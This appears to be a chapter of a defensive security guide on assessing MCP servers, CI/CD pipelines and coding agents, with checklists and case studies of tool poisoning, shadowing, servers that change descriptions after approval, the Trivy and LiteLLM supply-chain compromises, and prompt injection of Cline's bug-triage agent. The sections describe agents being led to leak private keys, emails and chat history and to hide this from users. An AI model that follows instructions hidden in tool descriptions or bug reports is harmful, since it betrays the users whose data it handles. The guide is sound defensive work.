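A default behavior can also give clients more access than they need. A token's permissions are called *scopes*, and a server should specify which ones a request requires. If it doesn't, the client requests every scope the server has published. A developer who publishes a full list but forgets to specify what each request needs may end up issuing tokens with every permission.

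### A checklist for one server

An assessor should run these checks in a copy of the system, with test accounts and invented data. The input checks apply to every tool, since one tool with poor input handling can expose the whole server. If a check doesn't apply, such as the login checks for an STDIO server, the assessor should write down why. A server that fails any check should not have access to customer data until someone repairs it.

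| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The server's account can reach only what its tools need | The server can read other programs' files or credentials |
| Launch command | Only named administrators can change any part of it | A user, a web request or the model can change it |
| Network access | Only the intended machines can connect | A scan from elsewhere gets a reply |
| Requests from websites | The server refuses a request with an unknown Origin header | The server answers it |
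| Login | Every private tool refuses a missing or expired token | Any private tool runs |
| Token audience | The server refuses a valid token issued for another service | The server accepts it |
| Access to records | One test customer can't use another's order number or handle | The server returns or changes the other customer's data |
| Calls to other services | The server uses its own credential or an exchanged token | The server forwards the caller's token |
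| Commands and queries | Special characters in the input remain plain text | They change the command or query |
| File paths | The server refuses a test file outside its folder, even through a link | The server returns the file |
| Web addresses | The server refuses an internal test address, even after a redirect | The test address receives a request |
| Logs | Each call leaves a record of the caller, tool and result, without any tokens | A test call is missing, or the log contains a token |

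## Checking what MCP servers tell the model and how they change

An MCP server can pass every check of its code and still mislead the main model through its tool descriptions. These are documentation, but they are also part of the model's input, and the model may follow a sentence in them as an instruction.

*Tool poisoning* means hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description or other metadata. The tool can still work correctly. For example, a weather server could return accurate forecasts while its poisoned description changes what the assistant does with customers' addresses.

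### How one server's text affects another server's tools

Invariant Labs, a company that makes security software for AI agents, publicised the problem in its *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), which reports two experiments with the code editor Cursor. In the first, a tool for adding two numbers had an extra input for notes, and the tool's description told the model to fill that input with the contents of two private files, one of them a login key. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor's agent read both files and sent them to the server. Cursor did ask the user to confirm the call, but the dialog didn't show the key.

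The other experiment added a trusted server that could send email. The addition tool's description now claimed that all emails had to go to a particular address. The agent then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient, and didn't mention the change. The agent didn't have to call the addition tool, because the trusted server sent the emails. Invariant Labs calls this *shadowing*.

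MCP hosts keep a separate connection to each server, which should stop one server from interfering with another. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains that this separation doesn't help because the model reads text from every server and carries out the attack itself. At the parcel company, the weather server's description could contain an instruction to include the customer's name and address in every forecast request. The customer-database server would receive an ordinary lookup, and the weather server would receive the customer's details as ordinary input.

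### The WhatsApp demonstration

A week later, the same researchers showed that a server could also wait until it had been approved before changing its description. In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), an agent has access to two servers. A trusted server reads and sends the user's WhatsApp messages, and the attacker's server offers a random fact of the day.

1. The first time the fact server starts, it gives a harmless description, and the user approves the tool.
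2. The next time, it gives a different description for the same tool. The new text tells the model to send WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and to attach the user's earlier messages.
3. The client doesn't tell the user that the description has changed.
4. The user asks the agent to send somebody a message. The agent follows the new description and asks the trusted server to send the message, with the chat history attached, to the attacker.

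The agent still asked for confirmation before sending, but the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The stolen messages were further to the right, outside the visible part of the field. Users who know their contacts by name rather than by number could easily have approved the message.

WhatsApp's encryption did not protect the messages, because the agent was reading them on the user's behalf. Sandboxing the fact server would not have helped either, because the server's code did nothing harmful.

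The attack could only steal messages that were already in the model's input, for example because the agent had just listed the user's chats. The post also doesn't report how often the attack worked. In another experiment, the researchers used no malicious server and instead sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. They got the agent to leak the user's contacts, but had to adapt the text to where it would appear. They suspect that models give more weight to a tool's description than to its results. If so, descriptions deserve even more careful review than tickets or documents.

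### postmark-mcp

In September 2025 the security company Koi found a real MCP server that had turned malicious after an update. Postmark, an email delivery service, had published the code of its own MCP server on GitHub, and somebody else copied it and released it on npm as postmark-mcp. According to Koi, the first 15 versions worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the impostor a blind copy of every email. Postmark says it had not published its server on npm before the incident.

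The developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September, according to The Hacker News (2025). OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, appeared on 26 September. The package seems to have been harmless for only about two days, whereas Koi warns about tools that stay legitimate for months before they become malicious.

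The number of victims is unknown. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that a fifth were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the developer would have received 3,000 to 15,000 a day. Koi acknowledges that these estimates are guesses. The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads, and since one organisation can download a package many times, 300 could be far too high.

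The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked for an explanation, but installed copies kept working. Users had to remove the package themselves, search their email logs for the developer's address and replace any credentials they had sent by email.

Koi says nothing else changed in version 1.0.16, so comparing tool descriptions would not have revealed the attack. Blocking connections to unknown sites probably wouldn't have helped either, since a blind copy leaves through the same email service as the original. Pinning an earlier version would have prevented the theft. A company could also have caught it by comparing the code of the two versions, or by sending a test email and checking the provider's log for extra recipients.

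### A server that changed during use

A malicious server can also delay its attack until after a tester has checked it. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that Pillar Security discovered in August 2026. Within 74 minutes, one GitHub account proposed 23 changes to other people's projects. Most of these changes would have added the attacker's server to the project's MCP configuration.

The server offered to format and summarise text. It counted each client's tool calls and, after the third, began to return different tool descriptions and prompt templates. These contained instructions for the agent to look for login keys and cloud credentials and to hide the search from the user. A tester who connected, read the descriptions and tried each of the two tools once would have seen nothing wrong.

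When Fogel reviewed the 23 proposals, four were still open and the projects had closed the other 19 without merging them through GitHub. The campaign may therefore have had no victims, but it shows that a client needs to check descriptions during a session as well as at the start.

### What the August 2026 census found

Honest servers also change, which makes malicious changes harder to notice. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often servers in the official public MCP registry change. A snapshot from August 2026 contained 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Kraishan could scan the source code of 14,353 of these servers.

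For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version's description, packages and network addresses with those of the version before. At least one of these had changed in 51.1% of the servers. In 40.6%, at least one change was "silent", meaning the identifiers stayed the same but the description or destination changed. Half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared.

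Most of these silent changes are probably harmless. They include any rewrite of a server's description, even to correct a spelling mistake, and 36.4% of the servers had a rewritten description. The 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their name but moved their network address to a different host are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

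The census can't show how often tool descriptions change, because none of the 72,606 records contains the tool definitions. The registry describes the server as a whole, and the server sends its tool definitions when a client connects. A server like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration could change its instructions to the model without any change to its registry entry. Kraishan recommends that the registry store a copy of the tool definitions for each version, and that clients ask for consent again when a server moves to another host.

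Servers with silent changes also had 2.96 times the odds of at least one serious alert from Kraishan's scanner, compared with other servers. For example, if 8% of the other servers had such an alert, about 20% of the servers with silent changes would have one.

The changes didn't necessarily cause the flaws. Kraishan suggests that careless development leads to both. Project size could also explain the link, because a larger project may change more often and gives the scanner more code to flag. Kraishan found in another analysis that alerts became much more common as codebases grew, but the comparison of changing and stable servers didn't adjust for size. Frequent silent changes are a reason to look at a server more closely, but they aren't evidence that it is unsafe.

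Popularity was also a poor guide, since a project's number of GitHub stars had almost no correlation with its number of alerts.

### How to read a scanner's alerts

Kraishan's scanner searched code for 31 patterns associated with eight kinds of weakness. To find out how many alerts were real, Kraishan checked 42 alerts by hand for each kind except tool poisoning, which produced no alerts. The table shows four of the seven kinds checked.

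| Kind of weakness | Real, out of 42 alerts | Precision | Servers with alerts | Corrected share of all scanned servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency without a fixed version | 39 | 0.93 | 425 | 2.75% |
| Forwarded caller's token | 33 | 0.79 | 98 | 0.54% |
| Open to the network without a login | 30 | 0.71 | 1,373 | 6.83% |
| Command injection | 7 | 0.17 | 152 | 0.18% |

At a precision of 0.17, about 17 of every 100 command-injection alerts are real flaws. The sample was small, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 31. Precision is low because the scanner can find code that runs a command but can't determine whether an outsider's text ever reaches that code. A missing version number is easier to detect because it is visible in a single line.

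These differences affect how a company should use a scanner. If each alert takes half an hour to check, finding one real flaw takes about three hours with command-injection alerts and about 38 minutes with forwarded-token alerts. The parcel company could let the more precise alerts stop a release automatically, but should have another tool or a person trace the data behind a command-injection alert before it stops a release. It should also measure the scanner's precision on its own code, as it measures the input filter on its own traffic.

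Kraishan corrects the share of affected servers with the formula

corrected share = (k / n) × precision,

where k is the number of servers with an alert and n is the number scanned. For command injection, this gives 152 / 14,353 × 7 / 42, or about 0.18%, compared with 1.06% before the correction. For all serious weaknesses together, the share falls from 11.1% to roughly 7.6%.

The formula corrects for false alarms but not for flaws the scanner missed. Kraishan also read 120 files without alerts and found real problems in two (1.7%), both involving forwarded tokens. The scan covered 248,817 files, so if those 120 were typical, the scanner missed problems in about 4,000 files, nearly as many as its 4,719 alerts. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only two cases, but the true share of servers that forward tokens could be well above 0.54%.

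One person labelled all 414 examples, so it is unclear how often a second reviewer would have disagreed. Kraishan wrote the rules down in advance and counted every undecidable alert as false, which would tend to understate precision.

Kraishan found no tool poisoning among 14,353 servers and puts the highest plausible share at 0.027%. But the scanner extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories, and based on those alone, the upper limit would be about 0.09%. Since there were no examples to check, nobody knows how well the scanner detects poisoning. It would miss disguised instructions, and a remote server can send text that doesn't appear in its published code.

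Hasan and colleagues got a very different result when they examined 1,899 open-source servers in 2025. They found tool poisoning in 5.5%, or about 104 servers, and general vulnerabilities in 7.2%, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The 7.2% is close to Kraishan's 7.6%, but the two studies looked for different things. The gap in poisoning rates seems much more likely to come from a difference in what the two scanners counted than from a real fall from 5.5% to almost nothing. Kraishan says that published vulnerability rates in general can't be compared unless each study measures its own precision.

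### How client applications handled poisoned tools

Registries and scanners don't reliably catch poisoned descriptions, so the client is the last place to stop them. Huang and colleagues tested seven client applications in November 2025 and published the results in March 2026. They connected each client to a server with poisoned tools, made an ordinary request and recorded what happened. The four attacks were meant to read private files, record the user's other tool calls, create a link with a disguised destination, and download and run a script.

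| Client | Read files | Record tool calls | Disguised link | Run a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Blocked | Partial | Blocked | Blocked |
| Cline | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Continue | Blocked | Blocked | Partial | Blocked |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Blocked | Partial |
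| Cursor | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |

Of the 28 tests, 16 ended with the attack blocked, 7 with partial success and 5 with full success. The clients did little of the blocking themselves. Five of the seven clients didn't check descriptions before passing them to the model, and Cline and Gemini CLI checked them only partly. In Claude Desktop and Continue, the private files stayed safe because the model refused to read them. Gemini CLI and Claude Code blocked the disguised link only because they run in a text terminal, where the attack couldn't create one.

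Huang and colleagues conclude that the client matters more than the model. Their tests can't establish this, because the clients didn't all use the same model. Cursor ran on its default models, Gemini CLI on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Langflow on an older Claude model than most of the other clients used. Cursor's poor results could be partly due to its models.

The script test is also hard to interpret. Cursor and Cline ran the script when the tester explicitly told them to, which favours an attacker more than a hidden instruction would. Each test has a single verdict, so the results don't show whether a blocked attack would succeed on another attempt.

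The results are a year old and apply only to the versions tested, so the parcel company shouldn't choose a client from this table. It can repeat the tests on its own client, with invented data in the private files. It should run them again whenever it changes the model, because the results may depend mostly on the model.

### Why pinned servers still changed

The code that a local MCP server runs can change even when the server is pinned to one release. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* that a pin often covers only the server itself and not the packages it depends on. James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found that one pinned server had run with 15 different sets of packages in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 had changed, including its encryption package and the official MCP toolkit.

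A program called uvx, which downloads and runs Python packages, had started the server. The server's developers had published a *lock file*, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, but uvx ignored it. Instead, uvx read the looser list of requirements and downloaded the versions current at the time whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. One server started 162 times in a week. Most of these starts reused an existing copy, but the machine had stored 19 different builds of the same release.

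A malicious release may be online for only a few hours, so a company that rebuilds often has more chances to download one. The consequences could have been serious here, because this administrator's MCP servers connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* describes a similar risk for JavaScript servers. Attackers had compromised npm packages that the official MCP toolkit for TypeScript indirectly depended on, so any server built with the toolkit was potentially exposed.

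Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetches new dependencies at every launch, installation or build. The sample wasn't random, but the problem doesn't seem limited to a few badly configured machines.

Corelight also tested a fix on five servers. It pinned each one to an exact version of its code, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, turned off update checks, and started it directly instead of through the launcher. Over two weeks the five servers started 457 times, and their packages always matched the original list.

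But locked packages don't receive security fixes, so somebody has to check them for known flaws. When Corelight locked one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains every night and releases any fix the next morning.

Docker pins each local server in its MCP catalogue to one *commit*, a recorded state of the server's code. But the server at Corelight shows that pinning the commit doesn't necessarily pin the dependencies. If the parcel company uses a ready-made container image, which packages a program with its dependencies, it should pin the hash of the whole image.

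A company can't pin a remote server to a fixed version, because the operator can replace the code at any time. The company can only check whether what the server sends has changed.

### Approving a server and detecting changes

Before approving a server, a reviewer should read the full text that the model will receive, including tool names, descriptions, input definitions and prompt templates, not the shortened version in a settings window. A mention of another tool, a request for data the tool doesn't need or an instruction to keep something from the user is a reason to reject the server. The reviewer should also confirm that the publisher is who it seems to be. This check would have exposed postmark-mcp before its first malicious version.

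The company should then store a hash of each approved definition, along with the text so that a reviewer can see what has changed. The application should compare the hashes on every connection and whenever the server sends a new list of tools during a session. If they differ, it should switch the tool off until somebody approves the new version. It should do the same if a remote server moves to another host.

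Approval works only if people read what they approve. Servers change so often that employees would soon click through without reading if they had to approve every change themselves. The parcel company can avoid this by locking its local servers, so that new descriptions normally arrive only with planned updates, and by having one team review the text and code together. For the weather server, the company could also write its own tool description and show the model that instead of the author's.

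None of these measures catches every kind of change:

| Change | Does pinning the server's version stop it? | Does locking all dependencies as well stop it? | Does comparing descriptions detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new version steals data but keeps its descriptions | Yes | Yes | No |
| A dependency releases a malicious version | No | Yes | Only if it alters a description |
| Code already installed switches to a poisoned description | No | No | Yes |
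| A remote server changes its descriptions | Not possible | Not possible | Yes |
| A remote server changes only its code | Not possible | Not possible | No |

OWASP's *MCP04:2025* lists further signs, including dependencies that appear without notice, calls to unknown sites and sudden changes in how an agent behaves. These can help with the last row, though a remote server that quietly copies the data it receives may show none of them.

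The remaining protection is to keep servers of unequal trust apart. A stranger wrote the weather server, and the customer-database server holds every customer's address, so a model that can call the database server shouldn't read text from the weather server. The parcel company could have ordinary code request the forecast for the depot's town and pass the model only a few checked values, such as the wind speed and whether there is a storm warning. The weather server's descriptions and free text would then never reach the model. For tasks that need a model to read a stranger's text, the company can use a second model without access to customer data and accept only answers in a fixed format.

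An assessor can test these controls with a harmless server. The assessor approves the server, changes one word in a tool description and reconnects, then repeats the test with a change that appears only after several tool calls. In both cases the application should switch the tool off and show the reviewer the old and new text. To test the lock, the assessor can start each local server several times over a week and compare its installed packages with the list made at approval.

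## Checking the build and release pipeline

The parcel company's build pipeline installs the packages that reviewers have approved, so an attacker who controls the pipeline can replace any of them. In March 2026 attackers took over the release process of Trivy, a scanner that many pipelines use to check for known security flaws, and added code that stole credentials. Five days later, two malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway appeared on PyPI.

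### What a build job can use

A build job runs on a *runner*, a machine that the company or its pipeline service provides. Besides the company's code and packages from a registry, the job may download software from the operating system's archive and container images. Jobs on GitHub can also include *actions*, ready-made steps that other people publish in their own repositories. The job runs an action's code as though the company had written it.

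The pipeline service also gives the job credentials, usually as *environment variables*, which are named values that every program in the job can read. The service replaces the credentials with asterisks only in its logs. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that on GitHub's own runners, the malicious Trivy code searched the memory of the program that ran the job. An assessor should therefore assume that any tool in a job can take every credential the job has.

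### Why a label is weaker than a hash

Most repositories use Git, which gives each commit a hash calculated from its content and history. A *tag* is a readable label, such as a version number, that points to a commit. Anyone with enough access to the repository can point the tag at a different commit. A job that uses the tag will then run the new code, even though nobody at the company has changed anything. If the job specifies the full hash instead, it will get either the original code or an error.

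Container images have the same weakness. The "latest" tag is supposed to move with each release, so a job that uses it pulls whatever image the publisher, or someone with the publisher's password, last uploaded under that tag.

Pinning a PyPI package to a version number is safer than pinning to a tag but weaker than pinning to a hash. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen publishing credential could add a new file to a years-old release. PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days, according to a notice quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Checking hashes would have protected a company from such an attack, though PyPI knew of none.

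### How attackers took over Trivy

According to the security company StepSecurity, an automated bot stole an access token on 28 February from Trivy, an open-source project run by Aqua Security. The bot exploited a job that had access to the project's secrets and ran when outsiders proposed code changes.

Aqua Security disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials. It later found that this replacement was "not fully comprehensive" and that the attacker still had access through valid credentials. According to the project's advisory in the GCVE vulnerability database, the team revoked the credentials over a few days rather than all at once, so the attacker may have used a token that still worked to copy the new secrets.

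The security company Boost Security first reported that Aqua had never replaced the stolen token, but later corrected this. Some of the project's scheduled jobs failed between 28 February and 1 March and then recovered, which suggests that someone had replaced the token they used. Aqua's mistake was apparently to leave other credentials working while it issued new ones. A team can avoid this by revoking all its credentials first, although its builds will stop until it issues replacements.

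At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's main GitHub action, and all seven tags of a second action, to malicious commits. They also used the project's release automation to publish a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. The altered action stole credentials before running a normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

The false commits were hard to spot because each one copied the author, date and description of the commit it replaced. But the copies lacked the GitHub signatures that many of the originals had. Some were also dated 2021 but built on a commit from March 2026. GitHub's "Immutable" badge didn't help identify the altered tags because it appeared beside them too. Aqua thinks the attackers may have locked the tags after moving them.

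Aqua removed the malicious files within hours, but the attackers got back in and published two more malicious versions as container images on 22 March. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns that anyone who downloaded the affected images between 19 and 23 March, including through the "latest" tag, may have had credentials stolen.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, identify three weaknesses in LiteLLM's pipeline, which used Trivy for security checks. All its steps shared one environment, that environment contained permanent publishing credentials, and the scanning step didn't specify a version of Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff believe a malicious copy of Trivy read the credentials during a scan.

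Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* supports part of this account. The scanning job had access to more than 230 secrets, including credentials for PyPI, databases and many model providers. But in every run that Boost Security sampled from 19 to 24 March, the job installed Trivy 0.69.3, which was clean. LiteLLM didn't use Trivy's GitHub actions either. If Trivy was the route, somebody may have run a malicious copy in another job or on a developer's machine.

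An advisory from the group that maintains Python's packaging tools also attributes the theft to Trivy, according to The Hacker News (2026). The connection is therefore likely, but nobody has publicly identified the machine that leaked the credential.

Accounts also differ on how the releases reached PyPI. The security company CloudSEK says LiteLLM's own build produced and published them, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports early evidence that the attacker uploaded them directly, bypassing the official pipeline. A direct upload is more plausible because neither version had a matching release in LiteLLM's GitHub repository.

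The attacker published LiteLLM version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the code ran whenever a machine with the package installed used Python for anything.

A mistake in that file made it start another copy of Python, which ran the file again, and so on until the machine crashed. The crash led the AI research company FutureSearch to notice the malware, which had arrived through the Cursor plugin mentioned earlier. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) was the first report to PyPI.

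Users had trouble finding information on LiteLLM's GitHub page. Boost Security found that the attackers had used a maintainer's account to close the public warning about an hour after it appeared. Of the 334 comments under the warning, 293 were generic messages, such as thanks for a helpful tip. These came from 123 accounts that the attackers had probably stolen from real developers.

### What the malicious releases collected

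Both releases searched for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and SSH keys, then encrypted what they found and sent it to the attackers. The environment variables included keys for OpenAI and Anthropic models, which a company that uses LiteLLM is likely to have.

The malware could also spread through Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a group of machines. If it found a Kubernetes token, it tried to read all the secrets stored for the group and install a back door on every machine.

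LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because, according to LiteLLM, its build pins dependencies and doesn't rely on the malicious PyPI packages. Avoiding those packages matters more than pinning dependencies, because the malicious code was in LiteLLM itself. A company that built its own image that day and installed LiteLLM without specifying a version could still have received the malware.

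The official image may have escaped compromise partly by luck. According to Dholakia and Jaff, the credentials for publishing container images were in the same environment as the PyPI credential. If the attackers had those too, they could have uploaded a malicious image. Pinning the official image's dependencies would not have protected customers from that, but customers who had already pinned the hash of the whole image would have been safe.

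### How long the releases were available

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, with PyPI blocking downloads at 11:25 UTC. But PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which would put the quarantine at about 13:11 UTC.

PyPI's figure is the most credible. PyPI controls the downloads, and it received the first report at about 11:58, 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. In that minute, FutureSearch downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI and found the malicious file in it, which contradicts FutureSearch's figure of 46 minutes. A company checking its records should use the longer period that LiteLLM recommends, from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC.

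The download counts differ for the same reason. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, or about 1,000 a minute. PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the full period, or about 800 a minute. Download counts do not measure the number of victims.

### Did the attack expose 2,500 companies?

In August 2026 CloudSEK published a list of more than 2,500 companies, drawn from files the attackers had collected, and described 434,000 pipelines as potentially exposed. It later told The Hacker News that the 434,000 are captured files and events, not separate pipelines. CloudSEK cautions that the figures describe "reconstructed exposure" and don't prove that every listed company was breached.

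CloudSEK's "high confidence" label means that a file probably came from a particular company's systems. It doesn't mean that anyone used a stolen credential, or even that the file contained one. Volkswagen, for example, has this label, with 2,242 recorded pipeline runs but no exposed secrets.

A second company, Hudson Rock, obtained what seems to be the same collection. Its *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) counts 433,909 files and links 118,829 of the captures from runners to 2,488 company domains. Many other files contain working passwords but nothing to identify their owner, so a company may still be exposed even if its name doesn't appear.

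Most of the exposure seems to have come from Trivy, even though both companies' reports focus on LiteLLM. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) examined the dates in 2,188 organisations' records. The earliest record was from 19 March, 22 minutes after the attackers moved Trivy's tags, and 2,085 organisations (95%) had appeared before 24 March, so at most 103 could have been exposed through LiteLLM alone. Others may have been exposed through both, and the collection may be incomplete.

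Far fewer breaches are confirmed. The Hacker News reports that the attackers entered the code repositories of Checkmarx, a security company, and that Mercor said the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it. The European Union's cybersecurity service concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account.

### Which controls would have stopped the attack

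The attack had several steps, and no single control would have stopped all of them. The table shows where each would have helped.

| Control | Builds run malicious Trivy code | Attackers steal and use LiteLLM's publishing credential | Users install malicious LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning by hash | Prevents it | No effect once malicious code runs | Prevents it |
| Waiting period | Prevents it for new versions, not for moved tags | No effect once malicious code runs | Prevents it |
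| Short-lived publishing identity | No effect | Prevents the direct upload | No effect once the release is online |
| Separate jobs | No effect | Prevents it if the theft happened in the scanning job | No effect |
| Signed build record | No effect | No effect | Prevents it if users reject releases without one |

Pinning by hash covers the most steps, but companies have to do it for everything they download. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version each time. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depended on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions. The developers of many of these packages may have had lock files for their own builds, but a lock file doesn't protect people who install the finished library.

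A pinned action can also download other software by tag. According to Trivy's advisory, pinned copies of the main action are safe only if they date from after 9 April 2025. This is probably because older copies fetched the second action by tag.

The main drawback of pinning is that somebody has to test and install every update, including security fixes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* describes a routine LiteLLM upgrade in June 2026 that stopped the company from charging its customers for six and a half days.

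### How long to wait before updating

With a waiting period, the installer ignores any version published in the last few days. PyPI gives three days as an example, which would have been more than enough to avoid both LiteLLM releases. A waiting period would not have protected against Trivy's moved tags, because those versions appeared to be months or years old.

A waiting period works only if someone finds the malware in the meantime. If every company waited, fewer people would run new releases and notice a crash, as FutureSearch did. PyPI relies on security researchers who scan new packages whether or not they plan to use them. In the same campaign, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic block on malicious versions of another package, telnyx, after 3 hours and 42 minutes. But quieter malware can go undetected for longer. A public database did not list the malicious version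 of postmark-mcp until nine days after its release, so a three-day wait would not have been enough.

Waiting also delays security fixes, which is becoming more dangerous because attackers can use AI agents to work out from a public fix how to exploit the flaw it repairs. For this reason, LiteLLM now gives some organisations its most serious fixes privately before publishing them. Two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the waiting period for security updates by default. The parcel company should make the same exception, but have someone compare the new code with the old before installing it.

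### Protecting the publishing credential

A stolen PyPI token normally works until somebody revokes it. With PyPI's *Trusted Publishers* feature, maintainers instead tell PyPI which repository and job may publish the package. When that job runs, the build service sends PyPI a signed statement identifying the job, and PyPI returns a token that soon expires. An attacker who had copied LiteLLM's environment variables days earlier would have had no valid token for uploading a package, if the maintainers had also deleted their old tokens.

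The feature is free but works with only some build services. PyPI lists GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState. LiteLLM used CircleCI, so it had to move its publishing job to GitHub. The feature also can't stop an attacker who controls the approved job. Datadog Security Labs says later malware from TeamPCP, the group blamed for the March attacks, abused short-lived identities in this way.

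Splitting the pipeline into separate jobs limits what a malicious tool can steal. A scanner needs to read the code, but it doesn't need a publishing credential. After the attack, LiteLLM began to divide its pipeline into unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing, each in its own environment. This takes more work to set up and can slow down releases, because files have to pass between jobs. Those files are also a risk, because a malicious scanner that can alter the finished package can tamper with the release without the publishing credential. The publishing job should therefore take the package directly from the build job and check its hash.

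The company can also require a person to approve each release. This would stop an attacker who has only one employee's access. But in LiteLLM's separate compromise of October 2026, the attacker approved the release with a second maintainer's stolen token, according to GitGuardian (2026).

### What a signed build record proves

A signed build record, also called *provenance*, contains a package's hash and states which repository, commit and job produced it. The build service signs the record so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The malicious LiteLLM releases came from outside the project's pipeline, so they could not have had a valid record from it. If LiteLLM had already been publishing these records and its users had set their systems to reject releases without one, those systems would have rejected the malicious releases.

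The record only shows where a package came from. Trivy's own release automation built version 0.69.4, and LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed its malicious October release, so records for both could have been valid. Datadog Security Labs also found that TeamPCP had added signed provenance to releases of its malware. The records take little effort to produce, but users have to decide which repositories and jobs to trust, and what to do about the many packages without a record.

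### Testing the parcel company's pipeline

The parcel company should start by removing the credential for its live servers from every job except the last. This takes little work and limits the damage from tools that no one suspects, such as the protective library guardrails-ai. The company should then pin the tools in the last job by hash, since they can still use the credential.

An assessor can check the controls in a copy of the pipeline, with harmless packages and invented credentials:

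- A test program in the scanning job lists the names of all the credentials it can find. It should find none for publishing or for the live servers.
- The assessor moves a tag in a test repository that the build uses. The build should continue to run the old code.
- The assessor publishes a new version of a test package and starts a build. The build should ignore the new version until the waiting period ends or a named person approves an exception.
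- The assessor tries to publish from a laptop with each stored token. The registry should refuse every attempt.
- The assessor changes one file in a finished package and submits it for release under the original build record. The last job should reject it because the hash no longer matches.

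## Checking AI agents that work on code and releases

An AI agent that never publishes anything can still give attackers a way into a company's releases, even if the company pins every package and protects every publishing token. The parcel company's bug-sorting agent only labels bug reports, but it reads text from strangers and runs in the same pipeline as the release job. The makers of two AI coding tools, Cline and OpenAI's Codex, used similar agents. In 2026 researchers described how a bug report sent to either project could lead to control of that tool's releases.

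### Why an agent is riskier than an ordinary job

An ordinary GitHub Actions job can safely handle a stranger's bug report if it treats the text as data. On 1 September 2026, somebody posted at least 83 bug reports, comments and proposed code changes to 61 public GitHub repositories, each with a hidden command. Owen (2026) explains in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* that a command could run only if a job pasted the text directly into its shell code, the commands it gives the operating system. The security company Radware found evidence of this in two cases. A developer can spot the mistake by reading the job's file and fix it by passing the text as a variable.

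That fix doesn't protect an agent. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* found that Google's job for sorting bug reports was still vulnerable even though it passed the text as a variable, because the model read the text and could then use its tools. A model may follow an instruction in any wording, so there is no set of special characters to remove. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) concludes that letting a model run commands while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

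### From a bug report to Cline's release job

On 21 December 2025 Cline's developers added an agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort and answer bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by filing a report. The report's title went straight into the model's input, and the agent could run shell commands.

The developers had limited the agent's access to GitHub, so it could edit bug reports but not code. In *Clinejection* (2026), adnanthekhan, the security researcher who found the flaw, says the only important secret directly exposed was a key for Anthropic's models. An attacker could reach the publishing tokens through a *build cache*, which stores files that jobs would otherwise have to download or build again.

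On GitHub, any job that runs on a repository's main branch can read and write the same cache, even if its instructions never mention caching. Cline's nightly release job, which published a test version of the product, restored its outside packages from there. An attacker could have exploited this in four steps:

1. A bug report gets the agent to run the attacker's program.
2. The program fills the cache with junk. Jobs can't overwrite existing entries, but GitHub deletes the least recently used ones when the cache exceeds 10 GB.
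3. The program saves malicious files under the names that the release job will look for.
4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the release job restores these files and runs the attacker's code, which can then read the publishing tokens.

GitHub had made this easier a month before Cline added the agent. It used to delete excess cache entries only once every 24 hours, but since 20 November 2025 it has deleted them immediately, so an attacker can clear and refill the cache in a single run.

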